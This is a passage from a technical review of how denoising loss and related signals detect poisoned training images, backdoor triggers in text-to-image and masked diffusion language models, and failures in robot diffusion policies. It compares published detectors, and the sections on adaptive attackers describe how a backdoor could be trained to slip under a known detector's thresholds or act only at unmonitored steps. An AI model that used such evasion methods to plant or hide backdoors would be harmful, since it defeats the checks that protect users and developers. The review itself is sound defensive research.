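Styborski and colleagues computed losses at 21 timesteps for 1,000 clean images and 1,000 images with the loss-raising poison ADM+. The poison raised the loss at low and middle timesteps but made no difference at timestep 0 or at high timesteps. This fits the Gaussian example, in which an image's content hardly affects the loss at either extreme.

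Averaging the loss over all timesteps therefore weakens a filter's signal, and a filter that uses only high timesteps would miss this poison. It is less clear how well a filter at the right timesteps would work, because the comparison includes the spread of losses in each group but no AUROC or recall.

The poison also covers the whole image. The loss adds up errors from all positions, and the limit on visible change applies to each pixel separately, so a perturbation can change every pixel by the maximum allowed. When Styborski and colleagues trained on clean pictures, the loss fell mainly in the region of the new object. On pictures poisoned with ADM+, SDS+ or EA, it fell by the same proportion inside and outside that region, so training was also fitting the new word to the perturbed background. As with the faint Hello Kitty overlay, there would be no compact group of high-loss pixels for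 a pixel filter to discard.

Their defence, Safe-Zone Training, compresses the pictures as JPEG files, which weakens fine patterns, and trains only at higher timesteps, where the poison has less effect. It also uses a mask so that only errors in and around the object count. They tested it on CustomConcept101, a public set of pictures for this kind of training. The table shows how similar the generated images are to the clean originals according to DINOv2, an image-recognition network, with higher scores being better.

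| Training pictures | Aim of the poison | No defence | Steps 600 and above | JPEG | Mask | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| ADM+ | Raise the loss | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SDS+ | Raise the loss | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| ADM− | Lower the loss | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| SDS− | Lower the loss | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
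| EA | Change the latent | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| DA | Disrupt generation | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Average of the six poisons | | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.46 |

(The full defence starts at step 500 and uses a slightly enlarged mask, because stricter settings for both hindered learning.)

Loss-lowering poisons did less damage than loss-raising ones, but they still cut the similarity from 0.46 to 0.33 or less. Restricting the timesteps more than doubled the scores for ADM+ and SDS+ but lowered them for ADM− and SDS−. Averaged over all six poisons, restricting the timesteps alone brought almost no improvement. A defence developed on loss-raising poisons can evidently make the damage from loss-lowering ones worse.

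JPEG compression helped against all six. Before compression, latents of images with ADM+ contained more fine detail than clean latents, while those with ADM− or EA contained less. Compression brought both groups closer to clean latents. A loss-lowering poison thus seems to simplify an image's latent, which fits the general finding that simple images are easy to denoise.

With all three measures, the average for poisoned pictures reached 0.46, the same as for clean pictures without a defence. The method treats every picture the same way and doesn't require identifying the poisoned ones, so it works whether poisoning raises or lowers the loss. It does need a mask of the object to be learned, which is easy to supply for five photographs of one toy but much harder for a web collection in which any part of a picture may matter.

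### When the scoring model has trained on the poison

The filter in *Nightshade* relies on a scoring model that hasn't been trained on poisoned images, which may be hard to obtain. Developers often update existing models with newly collected images, and some of these may be poisoned, since people downloaded the Nightshade tool 250,000 times in the five days after its release. Once a model has trained on poisoned images, their loss under their original captions tends to fall, as with the triggered "deer" in the CIFAR-10 experiment. Poisoned images may then be marked by low loss instead of high loss.

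Researchers first used low loss as a warning sign in image classifiers. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and tracked the training loss, which for a classifier measures the error in the predicted label. In the first few passes through the data, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes. A trigger that always comes with the same label is easier to learn than the varied appearance of a class such as cats. The loss fell faster for stronger attacks, so an attacker cannot easily avoid this signal without weakening the backdoor.

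Removing the images with the lowest losses was not enough. Poisoned images had low losses on average, but some had high losses, and certain attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images. After about twenty passes, many clean images had low losses too.

Li, Koren and colleagues therefore changed the training to widen the gap. Whenever an image's loss dropped below 0.5, the next update raised it. Clean images stayed near that value, while many poisoned ones kept falling below it because the model learned them quickly. After 20 passes, the method isolated the 1% of images with the lowest losses. It then trained the model to mislabel those images, which broke the link between trigger and label, and continued normal training on the rest.

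Averaged over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.7% to 7.7%, and clean accuracy rose from 83.6% to 84.8%. The ASR remained higher for some attacks, including Blend (16%), which lays a second picture over the whole image, and Dynamic (18%), whose trigger changes from image to image. The method failed against both when most of the data was poisoned. At a poisoning ratio of 70%, the ASR was 62% for Blend and 69% for Dynamic, but only 5% for BadNets.

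Isolation can work with much lower recall than filtering, because a small and fairly pure sample of poisoned images is enough to unlearn the trigger. If 10% of the images are poisoned and the method isolates 1% of all images, its recall can't exceed 10%. That would be far too low for a filter, which has to find nearly all the poisoned images.

Low-loss isolation probably wouldn't work as well with a diffusion model. A classifier that recognises the trigger can predict the label and bring the loss close to zero. A diffusion model has to predict noise across the whole image, and a small trigger helps only with the few pixels it covers. In the earlier 100-pixel example, the trigger lowered the loss under the attacker's caption by only about 2%, which ordinary variation between images would easily hide.

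A poison that covers the whole image might leave a clearer trace. Styborski and colleagues found that training on ADM+ pictures did about as much damage after 1,000 steps as after 10,000, while results from clean pictures kept improving with longer training. This could mean that the new word picks up the poison early, as classifiers do. But it is weak evidence about full training, because so little of the model was trained.

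Later methods for classifiers often rely on signals other than loss. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes several. One tests whether a prediction stays the same when pixel values are amplified, and another compares features at a single revealing layer.

### Detectors that learn the perturbation

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes the most accurate detector reported for Nightshade images, which does not use the denoising loss. The University of Cambridge, where Foerster is a doctoral student, reports that the method detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. The method also removes the perturbation, which undoes the protection that artists wanted.

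*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes how the detector works. A network learns to suppress an image's visible content and reconstruct only the perturbation. The detector then computes the entropy of this reconstruction, a measure of how varied its values are, and flags the image if the entropy exceeds a threshold. A clean image has no perturbation to recover, so its reconstruction should be nearly blank.

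The 99.98% is not directly comparable with the loss filter's 47%. If it is the share of Nightshade images that the detector caught, the false positive rate is unknown. If it is the accuracy on equal numbers of protected and clean images, the false positive rate is at most 0.04%, and precision on a dataset with 1% poison would be at least 96%, compared with 4.5% for the loss filter.

Foerster and colleagues trained their detector on publicly available examples of poisoned images, so it may fail on perturbations unlike those examples. A loss filter needs only a clean diffusion model and could in principle detect previously unseen poisons.

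Martin and colleagues studied Nightshade and Glaze, a related tool that hinders models from copying an artist's style, to learn why current perturbations are so easy to recognise. They found that both tools leave regular patterns closely tied to the content of the picture. Applying one tool after the other made the patterns easier to detect. How easily a perturbation could be detected depended on how regular it was, how it was spread over the image and which spatial frequencies it used. Designers of a future tool could presumably vary all three, and would then have a good chance of evading a detector trained on today's examples.

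## Trigger detectors that run while a model generates

A loss filter can screen training images because the images already exist. The operator of an image generator has to judge a prompt, starting noise or a condition image before there is a finished picture on which to compute a denoising loss.

The model still predicts noise at every step. In a typical run of 50 steps, it receives the current noisy picture x_t and returns a prediction ε̂_t, from which a sampling rule computes a slightly cleaner picture. Each prediction also implies a finished image:

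x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂_t) / √ᾱ_t

Early in the run, this predicted image is a blur that shows little more than a layout. A detector can compare such predictions with the condition image, with one another, or with the predictions that clean prompts produce. It can also use signals inside the network.

### Predicted images and the condition image

Yu, Ding and colleagues (*DADet*, 2025) studied models that take an image as their condition, for example to fill in a missing part of a photograph. The attacker can alter this image but not the starting noise. Yu and colleagues found two early signs of an attack: the predicted image is unlike the condition image, and it is nearly the same whatever the starting noise.

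Their detector runs the first two steps from k different starting noises, which gives k predicted images P_1 to P_k. It then computes

D = (1/d) Σ_i ‖P_i − x_c‖²

H = Σ_{i<j} cos(P_i, P_j)

DAV = D · H

Here x_c is the condition image, d is the number of values in it, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two images are identical and near 0 when they are unrelated. The detector flags the input if the diffusion anomaly value (DAV) reaches a threshold.

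Suppose k is 3. For a clean photograph, each predicted image might have a mean squared distance of 0.3 from the condition image and a similarity of 0.5 to each of the other two. Then D is 0.9, H is 1.5 and the DAV is 1.35. For a triggered photograph, distances of 0.8 and similarities of 0.98 give a DAV of about 7.1. Yu and colleagues used thresholds between 1.1 and 2.6 in their backdoor tests.

D is closely related to the denoising loss. If we treat the condition image x_c as the clean example, we can calculate the noise that would turn it into x_t. The model's squared error in predicting that noise is ‖P − x_c‖² multiplied by ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ), the same factor that relates the denoising loss to one-step reconstruction error. But x_t did not come from the condition image, so even a perfect model would have an error.

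The signs appear early because the formula for the predicted image magnifies small changes in the predicted noise. At step 800 of 1,000, where about 3.6% of the signal variance remains in Yu and colleagues' setup, it magnifies them about fivefold. The changes an attack causes also point in much the same direction from step to step, so they add up. Under attack, they found a cosine similarity of 0.91 between the deviations at the start of the run and at step 400, compared with 0.28 for random disturbances of the same size.

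Yu and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks on photographs, each with two triggers and two target pictures, a hat and a cat. Precision was 0.97 to 1.00, recall was at least 0.99, and the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, was 0.98 to 1.00. They give the F1 score as 99% in their abstract and 98% in their introduction. For models without a condition image, they used H alone. On CIFAR-10, its precision and recall were both at least 0.99 against three attacks, similar to those of Elijah, an earlier defence for such models. In the abstract, they also report the 99% F1 score for CIFAR-10, but their results for that dataset list only precision and recall.

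The detector did less well on adversarial images, which disrupt an untampered model. F1 scores were at least 0.97 when the model produced variations of an image, but between 0.84 and 0.97 when it filled in missing parts (inpainting). The lowest inpainting score is given as 85% in the text.

If the backdoor test sets contained equal numbers of clean and triggered images, a precision of 0.98 with a recall of 0.99 implies a false positive rate of about 2%. At that rate, precision would fall to about 5% if one request in a thousand were triggered.

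Yu and colleagues set the threshold in a way that does not fix the FPR in advance. They compute the DAV of 500 clean images and, if the standard deviation exceeds 0.5, remove the highest and lowest values until it no longer does. The highest remaining value becomes the threshold. If this procedure removed ten values at each end, 2% of the clean images would be above the threshold. The threshold also varies between models. In the inpainting tests with adversarial images, it was 15.61 for one model and 4.41 for another.

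DADet requires full access to the model but little computation, taking six passes through the network when it uses three starting noises. It assumes that a normal output resembles the condition image, which is true of photo repair but not of a model guided by an edge map. H works best when the attacker's target is a single fixed picture. A trigger that turned every dog into a cat, with varied poses and settings, would leave much more diversity among the predicted images.

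### Noise predictions at adjacent steps

When the trigger is in a text prompt, there is no condition image to serve as a reference. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, compare each noise prediction with the next one. For a prompt c, they define Temporal Noise Consistency as

TNC_t(c) = (1/d) ‖ε̂_t − ε̂_{t−1}‖²

Timesteps count down during generation, so ε̂_{t−1} is the prediction that follows ε̂_t. Despite the name, a high value means the two predictions are inconsistent. With clean prompts, the values follow a stable curve over the run. A triggered prompt causes a spike at the steps where generation turns towards the attacker's target.

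The formula looks like the denoising loss with the next prediction in place of the true noise. With a sampler that adds no noise between steps, it equals the squared change in the predicted image, multiplied by ᾱ/(1 − ᾱ) at the second of the two steps. It therefore measures how much the predicted image changes, not whether the image is right. A model that predicted the attacker's target from the first step and kept predicting it could have a low TNC throughout.

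Wang and colleagues' standard sampler adds fresh noise, which makes the values vary more. Against one attack, the AUROC was 0.958 with this sampler and between 0.985 and 0.993 with three others that normally add none.

The detector needs a baseline from 500 clean prompts. For each timestep, it computes the mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t of the TNC values, then flags a prompt if its value exceeds

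μ_t + k_t · σ_t

at any step in roughly the first 60% of the run. The multiplier k_t is 2.5 where clean prompts vary most and rises to 6 where they vary least. A single multiplier of 3 would cause too many false alarms over a long run. If the values were normally distributed and independent, 30 checks would flag about 4% of clean prompts, and 300 checks would flag about a third. Wang and colleagues likewise found that low fixed multipliers did worse as the number of steps increased.

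They designed the method for an outside auditor who cannot see the model's weights. The company that runs the model gives the auditor a log of the model's noise predictions, an arrangement they call grey-box access. The model makes these predictions during generation anyway, so the extra computation is negligible. On average, the detector needed 8.3 steps per prompt. A clean prompt has to pass every check in the window, but generating its image already requires those steps.

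Wang and colleagues tested five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with 500 clean and 500 triggered prompts for each. Two versions of BadT2I add a fixed patch to the picture, one in response to an invisible character and the other in response to the sentence "I like this photo." The AUROC was 0.967 for the first and 0.958 for the second. It was 1.000 for VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole picture. Two attacks that swap one object for another were harder to detect. The AUROC was 0.804 for EvilEdit, which edits the model's weights so that "beautiful dog" produces a zebra, and 0.813 for an attack that uses personalised training to turn dogs into a particular toy.

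Even these two figures may be too high. The clean test prompts for EvilEdit never mentioned dogs, while all the triggered ones contained "beautiful dog" or "beautiful dogs", so a detector that reacted to any mention of dogs would get some credit for finding the trigger. Clean prompts with "dog" but without "beautiful" would have been a stricter test.

The average AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.825 on SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, in tests that left out VillanDiffusion. Stable Diffusion 3 does not predict plain noise, so Wang and colleagues compared successive noisy images instead. The average AUROC on that model was 0.876, calculated over only the two BadT2I attacks.

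The baseline also has to match the user's settings. Many generators have a guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the picture and also changes the size of the noise predictions. When Wang and colleagues kept a baseline made at a scale of 7.5 but changed the scale for the test prompts, detection got much worse, while the backdoor still worked every time. A baseline made at the same scale as the test prompts restored detection performance, so an operator would need one for each setting users can choose.

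### Learning how generation normally proceeds

A spike in the predicted noise is only one possible sign of a trigger. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes NDDL, a detector that uses several measurements and learns from clean prompts how those measurements usually change together.

At each step it summarises three things in a list of numbers r_t: the noisy latent, the predicted noise and the cross-attention weights, which determine how much each part of the picture draws on each word of the prompt. The noise measurements include the size of the prediction, its variance, its share of coarse and fine detail, and its change since the previous step. A small network learns to predict r_{t+1} from r_t and the timestep. (Here the index counts up as generation proceeds.) The error on a new prompt is

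E_t = (1/d) ‖r_{t+1} − r̂_{t+1}‖²

where d is now the length of the list and r̂_{t+1} is the small network's prediction. The detector averages this error over windows of five steps and takes the highest window as its score. In their tests, averaging over the whole run diluted the signal, while single steps gave limited performance.

This is a prediction error, like the denoising loss, but it comes from a second network that was never trained on triggered prompts. If that network's error on a normal transition is at most η, and a trigger shifts the transition by δ, then the error on the triggered transition is at least δ − η. The clean and triggered ranges therefore cannot overlap when δ exceeds 2η. Whether real triggers cause shifts that large has to be tested experimentally.

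Against five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, NDDL had AUROCs between 0.970 and 0.992. On two models that use a transformer, a different network design, its AUROCs were 0.927 and 0.917 against a single attack. NDDL requires full access to the model. Li, Liu and colleagues report no running times.

They also tested each group of measurements alone and in combination, using BadT2I. Alone, the predicted noise had an AUROC of 0.629, the cross-attention weights 0.623 and the latent 0.595. Noise and latent together reached 0.709, attention and latent reached 0.888, and all three groups reached 0.992.

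The low score for predicted noise is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' results. They detected BadT2I on the same version of Stable Diffusion with AUROCs of 0.938 and 0.965, using only changes in that noise. The prompts came from different collections, and NDDL reduces the noise to a few summary numbers, which may discard the spike. Wang and colleagues also found BadT2I early in the run, whereas Li, Liu and colleagues got their best results from steps 16 to 30 of 50 and their worst from the first 15.

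NDDL can also identify the trigger words. It replaces each word of a suspicious prompt with several bland ones, such as "the" or "with", and checks how far the score drops. This found all the trigger words in 98.8% of prompts with a one-token trigger and 89.2% of prompts with a whole-sentence trigger.

### Signals inside the network

NaviT2I (2025) examines the activity of the network's neurons instead of the predicted noise. It masks each word of the prompt in turn and records how much this activity changes at the first denoising step. It corrects for how much the word contributes to the meaning, since removing "dog" should matter more than removing "a", and flags the prompt if one word still stands out. Wang and colleagues report that it takes about seven passes per prompt, a number that grows with prompt length. The method needs access to the network's internal activity. It may also miss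 a backdoor that takes effect later in the run, which is how Wang and colleagues explain its AUROC of 0.658 on the personalised attack.

DAA (dynamic attention analysis, 2025) tracks cross-attention weights during generation. It relies on the end-of-text token, which closes every prompt, because the attention this token receives evolves differently when a trigger is present. Of its two versions, DAA-I treats each token's attention map separately, while DAA-S also models how the maps influence one another. Both need access to the attention weights.

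NaviT2I only covers up words, and DAA only observes. SET, a detector that Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, introduced, interferes with the attention mechanism itself. A cross-attention layer gives each word a score S, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to mix the words' contributions V. SET multiplies the scores by a factor λ first:

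R^λ = softmax(λS) · V

The softmax function converts the scores into weights. A factor below 1 makes the weights more equal, and a factor above 1 gives more weight to the highest-scoring word. SET uses factors of 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20 during the first five denoising steps and measures the squared distance between each R^λ and the normal response.

Suppose a prompt has two words that contribute 1 and 0 and have scores of 2 and 0. The first word has a weight of 0.88, so the response is 0.88. It falls to 0.60 with λ = 0.2 and rises to almost 1 with λ = 7. If the first word is instead a trigger with a score of 6, its weight is 0.998, and the response falls to 0.77 with λ = 0.2 but barely moves with λ = 7. The response changes less here for the triggered prompt than for the normal one. Other backdoors may make it change more, and Li, Li and colleagues note that the direction of the difference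 depends on the attack.

SET therefore learns the normal pattern of reactions from 1,000 clean prompts and flags deviations of any kind. A small network maps each pattern to a point. Training pulls the points for clean prompts towards a centre and fits a boundary around most of them. SET flags a new prompt as suspicious if its point falls outside this boundary. The method needs full access to the model. If each factor requires its own run of five steps, it takes 30 passes, including the normal run.

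Li, Li and colleagues provide the broadest comparison on shared attacks, all on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It includes T2IShield and UFID. T2IShield, which has two versions, FTT and CDA, looks for words whose attention maps have become unusually alike. UFID works without access to the model's internals. It alters the prompt, generates several pictures and flags the prompt if they are too similar, which took 200 denoising steps per prompt in Wang and colleagues' measurements. The table gives AUROCs.

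| Detector | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 0.999 | 0.733 | 0.723 | 0.363 | 0.409 | 0.645 |
| T2IShield, CDA | 0.999 | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.450 | 0.055 | 0.693 |
| DAA-I | 0.840 | 0.748 | 0.876 | 0.791 | 0.721 | 0.795 |
| DAA-S | 0.960 | 0.820 | 0.973 | 0.766 | 0.783 | 0.860 |
| NaviT2I | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.708 | 0.549 | 0.850 |
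| UFID | 0.374 | 0.999 | 0.287 | 0.490 | 0.137 | 0.457 |
| SET | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.834 | 0.929 | 0.951 |

Rickrolling uses a foreign character that looks like an ordinary letter as its trigger. Most detectors find it easily because that one token has an outsized effect. IBA uses the syntax of the sentence as its trigger instead of a particular word, and its designers also trained it to leave few traces in the model's internal responses. NaviT2I, which looks for a single suspicious word, performed close to chance against it.

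The AUROC of 0.055 for T2IShield's CDA version is far below chance, so triggered prompts nearly always received lower scores than clean ones. Reversing the rule would raise the AUROC to 0.945, higher than SET's, but would make the detector fail against Rickrolling, where the original rule is almost perfect. A defender who has not seen the attack cannot know whether to flag high or low scores, as was also the case with house numbers and the loss on CIFAR-10.

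SET ranked IBA prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.929, but its threshold was in the wrong place, so it classified only 64.9% of prompts correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. If clean and triggered scores followed normal distributions with the same spread, the best threshold would classify about 85% correctly. Finding that threshold requires triggered examples, which a defender does not have.

A more serious concern is that SET's performance varies sharply with its settings. Its average AUROC of 0.951 came from 1,000 clean training prompts. With 800 it was 0.618, with 1,200 it was 0.445, and with 1,500 it was 0.701. Measuring three steps instead of five gave 0.420, and seven gave 0.683. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that extra clean prompts can make the normal region too large. But AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a wider boundary cannot by itself lower it. Their explanation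 also does not account for the recovery at 1,500. A defender without examples of the attack could not know that 1,000 prompts and five steps were the right choice.

### Disagreement between published scores

Three of the papers tested some of the same older detectors against BadT2I and EvilEdit, and their results differ widely. Each column heading in the table gives the attack and the new detector introduced in the paper that reports the test. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the invisible-character trigger and the second for the sentence trigger.

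| Older detector | BadT2I, TNC | BadT2I, NDDL | BadT2I, SET | EvilEdit, TNC | EvilEdit, NDDL | EvilEdit, SET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaviT2I | 0.954 / 0.858 | 0.969 | 0.999 | 0.748 | 0.955 | 0.708 |
| UFID | 0.452 / 0.603 | 0.714 | 0.287 | 0.495 | 0.622 | 0.490 |
| T2IShield | 0.514 / 0.578 | 0.846 | 0.998 | 0.501 | 0.858 | 0.450 |

(The T2IShield figures from the TNC and SET tests are for the CDA version. Li, Liu and colleagues do not state which version they used.)

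T2IShield fails against BadT2I in one set of tests and is nearly perfect in another. The version of Stable Diffusion does not explain the gap for NaviT2I on EvilEdit, because Wang and colleagues got 0.697 on version 1.5, which the NDDL tests also used. The tests also used different prompt collections and target objects, and any of these differences may matter.

Some of the disagreement may come from how Li, Liu and colleagues calculated the AUROC. In their main comparison of five detectors and five attacks, the AUROC is always within about one percentage point of the accuracy. For example, T2IShield's accuracy of 84.8% on BadT2I would usually go with an AUROC of about 0.93 or more, but they report 0.846. This would be expected if they computed the AUROC from yes-or-no decisions instead of the underlying scores, and their figures would then be too low compared with those of the other two papers.

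Average AUROCs from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly. The figures for SET (0.951), NDDL (0.970 and above) and TNC (0.908) do not rank the three methods, because no test includes more than one of them.

### Language models that fill in hidden words

Some language models also work by diffusion. Masked diffusion language models hide words in a text instead of adding noise, and learn to predict the hidden words from those that remain. The denoising loss is the average of −log p over the hidden words, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct word.

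In a diffusion model that generates text, the prompt and the output are both text, so the prompt has its own denoising loss, unlike a prompt for an image generator. This loss can be computed by hiding words in the prompt and having the model restore them. A strange character inserted as a trigger would probably have a high loss, but an ordinary phrase such as "beautiful dog" would not.

A more specific measure is how far a word w in the prompt lowers the loss on a word y in the output:

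log p(y | w, rest) − log p(y | rest)

This is the pointwise mutual information of the two words, given the rest of the text. It has the same form as the difference between an image's loss with its caption and without it. If showing a trigger raises the probability of the attacker's word from 0.001 to 0.9, the loss on that word drops by about 6.8. But showing "San" may lower the loss on "Francisco" by as much. A detector would have to distinguish an implanted link from a normal one in the language, perhaps by checking whether a clean model has it too.

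### Comparison with the plain loss

None of the four papers on image models includes the denoising loss among the methods it compares. The closest is NDDL's test that uses only noise measurements, which describe the predicted noise without comparing it with any true noise.

Denoising loss could serve as a baseline once the model has generated a picture. The operator would add known noise to the picture and use a separate clean model to compute the loss under the user's prompt. A zebra produced for "beautiful dog" should have a higher loss under that prompt than under "a photo of a zebra". A small patch in the picture would be harder to detect this way. The method would require a full generation plus perhaps hundreds of further passes, and the clean model would have to cover the same subjects as the suspect one. Comparing the newer signals with this baseline would show whether they detect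 anything that the loss does not.

### Attackers who know the detector

The attacker trains or edits the model and can therefore adapt it to a known detector. *Backdoor Sentinel* tests this most thoroughly of the four papers. Wang and colleagues added a penalty to the attacker's training that pushes adjacent noise predictions closer together. Increasing the penalty made detection worse, but it also reduced image quality for both clean and triggered prompts.

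That attack was cruder than necessary because its penalty applied to every change between steps, including those that normal generation requires. An attacker with a clean copy of the model could work out the detector's thresholds and penalize only the part of a change that exceeds them, and only on triggered prompts. This should harm the pictures much less.

Wang and colleagues also tested a backdoor confined to the last 40% of the run, which the detector does not monitor, and the attack failed completely. When they confined it to the earlier steps, it succeeded every time, and the detector classified about 94% of prompts correctly. They explain that the late steps only refine details and can no longer change what the picture shows. An attack that targets only a fine detail, such as a texture or a faint watermark, might still succeed in those steps.

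Yu and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker only for adversarial images. The attacker tried to keep the output similar to the condition image, which weakened the attack. The researchers did not test a backdoor with many different target pictures, which would lower H even if its outputs did not resemble the condition image.

Li, Liu and colleagues report no test of NDDL against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could train a copy of NDDL's small network on clean prompts, then penalise the copy's prediction errors while implanting the backdoor. Li, Li and colleagues mention adaptive settings in their introduction, but they do not test an attacker who trains against SET. The nearest substitute is IBA, an attack designed to leave few traces inside the model. Five of the six older detectors and versions they tested scored below an AUROC of 0.75 against it. However, IBA predates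 SET, so it does nothing to hide the reaction to scaled attention that SET measures.

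## Applications to robot policies, sensor data and network activations

Outside image generation, engineers mostly use the denoising loss to look for faults rather than attacks. A robot that performs one task, or a chip from one production line, has a narrow range of normal behaviour, and its maker can record plenty of examples. Web images are far more varied, which is one likely reason the loss filter in *Nightshade* flagged so many clean images.

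### A robot that checks its own plan

A diffusion policy is a diffusion model that controls a robot. Conditioned on the current observation, such as camera images and joint positions, it generates a short sequence of future actions by denoising random numbers. It learns from an expert's demonstrations, so it can fail in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses the policy's loss to decide when the robot should ask for help. DAgger is an older method in which a robot learns from an expert's corrections. Diff-DAgger computes the loss on every observation and action sequence in the demonstrations, averaging each over 512 random draws of noise and timestep. The threshold for asking for help is a high quantile α of these losses, usually the 99th percentile.

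While the robot works, the policy generates an action sequence for the current observation. The program adds noise to this sequence, has the policy predict the noise given the same observation, and again averages the error over 512 draws to get the loss. If the loss exceeds the threshold K times in a row, the expert takes over and finishes the task. Otherwise the robot carries out its plan. K was 2 in most tasks, so that one brief fluctuation would not bring in the expert. After every few interventions, Lee and colleagues add the expert's actions to the training data, retrain the policy and compute a new threshold.

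The policy predicts a mixture of the noise and the clean actions, a target known as the V-objective, rather than the noise alone. At a given noise level, the squared error on this mixture equals the denoising loss divided by ᾱ, so errors at strong noise get more weight.

### Why a model's own output can have a high loss

It is not obvious that this should work, because the policy generated the actions itself and so might have a low loss on them, just as a poisoned image generator may have a low loss on its own pictures.

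For an ideal denoiser, the loss on its own samples depends on how widely those samples spread. If the observation nearly determines the action, there is little uncertainty about what lies under the noise. Suppose that one action value follows a normal distribution with variance s². Its expected loss is then

ᾱs² / (ᾱs² + 1 − ᾱ)

With s² = 1, this gives the average loss of ᾱ from the earlier Gaussian example. When 90% of the signal variance remains, the loss is 0.08 if the demonstrations agree closely and the policy's actions have a standard deviation of 0.1. If an unfamiliar observation spreads the actions to a standard deviation of 0.5, the loss rises to 0.69.

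The usual alternative is to train several policies and measure the variance of their actions, but this is misleading when a task has more than one good solution. Suppose half of the demonstrations steer left, with action values near −1, and half steer right, with values near +1. The variance is about 1, four times that of the spread-out actions, even though the policy has learned the task. The denoising loss at the same noise level is only 0.13, because a lightly noised action can still be matched to its route.

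This advantage disappears under stronger noise. When half of the signal variance remains, the loss is 0.45 for the two routes and 0.20 for the spread-out actions. Setting the threshold on demonstrations that include such choices partly compensates, because they also raise the threshold.

A real policy can also have a high loss because its predictions at different noise levels are inconsistent with each other. Training makes them roughly consistent for observations like those in the demonstrations, but nothing guarantees this for other observations.

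Neither mechanism responds directly to unfamiliarity, so a policy that makes the same wrong movement every time it encounters an unfamiliar scene may have a low loss there. An attacker could also plant a backdoor by adding demonstrations in which the robot drops its load whenever a certain sticker is on the table. The policy would learn a definite action for that sticker, and the loss on that action should also be low. Lee and colleagues did not test deliberate attacks.

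### How well the loss predicted failures

To test the alarm, Lee and colleagues trained policies that succeeded about half of the time and ran 100 simulated episodes of each task without an expert. They recorded whether each episode failed and whether the robot would have asked for help. They compared the alarm with two baselines: Ensemble-DAgger, which uses the variance among five policies, and ThriftyDAgger, which adds an estimate of failure risk. The table lists recall on failing episodes, followed by the false positive rate on successful ones.

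| Task | Diff-DAgger | Ensemble-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.88 / 0.23 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.95 / 0.79 |
| Pushing a block, one expert | 0.83 / 0.08 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.98 |
| Pushing a block, two experts | 1.00 / 0.48 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.58 / 0.34 |
| Plugging in a charger | 0.68 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.73 | 0.26 / 0.69 |

(The F1 scores that the paper gives for Diff-DAgger are within 0.01 of the plain average of its true positive and true negative rates in all four rows, so they may not be F1 scores in the usual sense.)

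The loss distinguished failures from successes much better than the baselines did, but it still made many errors. In the charger-plugging task, it missed about a third of the failures. In the pushing task with two experts, one expert preferred to rotate the block clockwise and the other counter-clockwise. With the threshold at the 90th percentile, the loss detected every failure in that task but also flagged nearly half of the successes.

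Successful episodes can cause far more false alarms than the quantile α suggests. An expert needs about 60 steps to stack the cubes. If run-time losses followed the same distribution as losses on the demonstrations, and were independent from step to step, an episode of that length would have less than a 1% chance of two losses in a row above the threshold. The actual rate was 23%. The gap probably has two causes. The threshold comes from expert actions that the policy had trained on, while the run-time losses come from its own actions in new situations. High losses also tend to occur together, so requiring two in a row removes fewer false alarms than it would if losses were independent.

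The requests for help came at useful moments. With the same number of demonstrations, the final policy plugged in the charger in 84% of episodes, compared with 49% for plain imitation and 47% for ThriftyDAgger. On a real robot that loads bread into a toaster, the success rate was 95%, compared with 80% for plain imitation, a difference of only three trials out of 20.

### Failure detectors that leave out the loss

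Two later studies compare methods for detecting failures in robot policies, but neither includes the diffusion loss. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, test nine scores within a method called FAIL-Detect. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, compare their detector, FIPER, with four earlier ones. They note that Diff-DAgger's loss cannot be applied directly to flow matching, a related type of generative model. However, three of their five tasks used an ordinary diffusion policy, so they could have tested the loss on those.

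The best score in FAIL-Detect, called logpZO, is nevertheless a close relative of the loss. It uses only the observation, not the planned actions. A separate network f trains on observations O from successful demonstrations. It receives mixtures of O and random noise Z, and learns to predict Z − O. To score a new observation, one feeds it in without any noise and computes

Z_O = O + f(O, 0)

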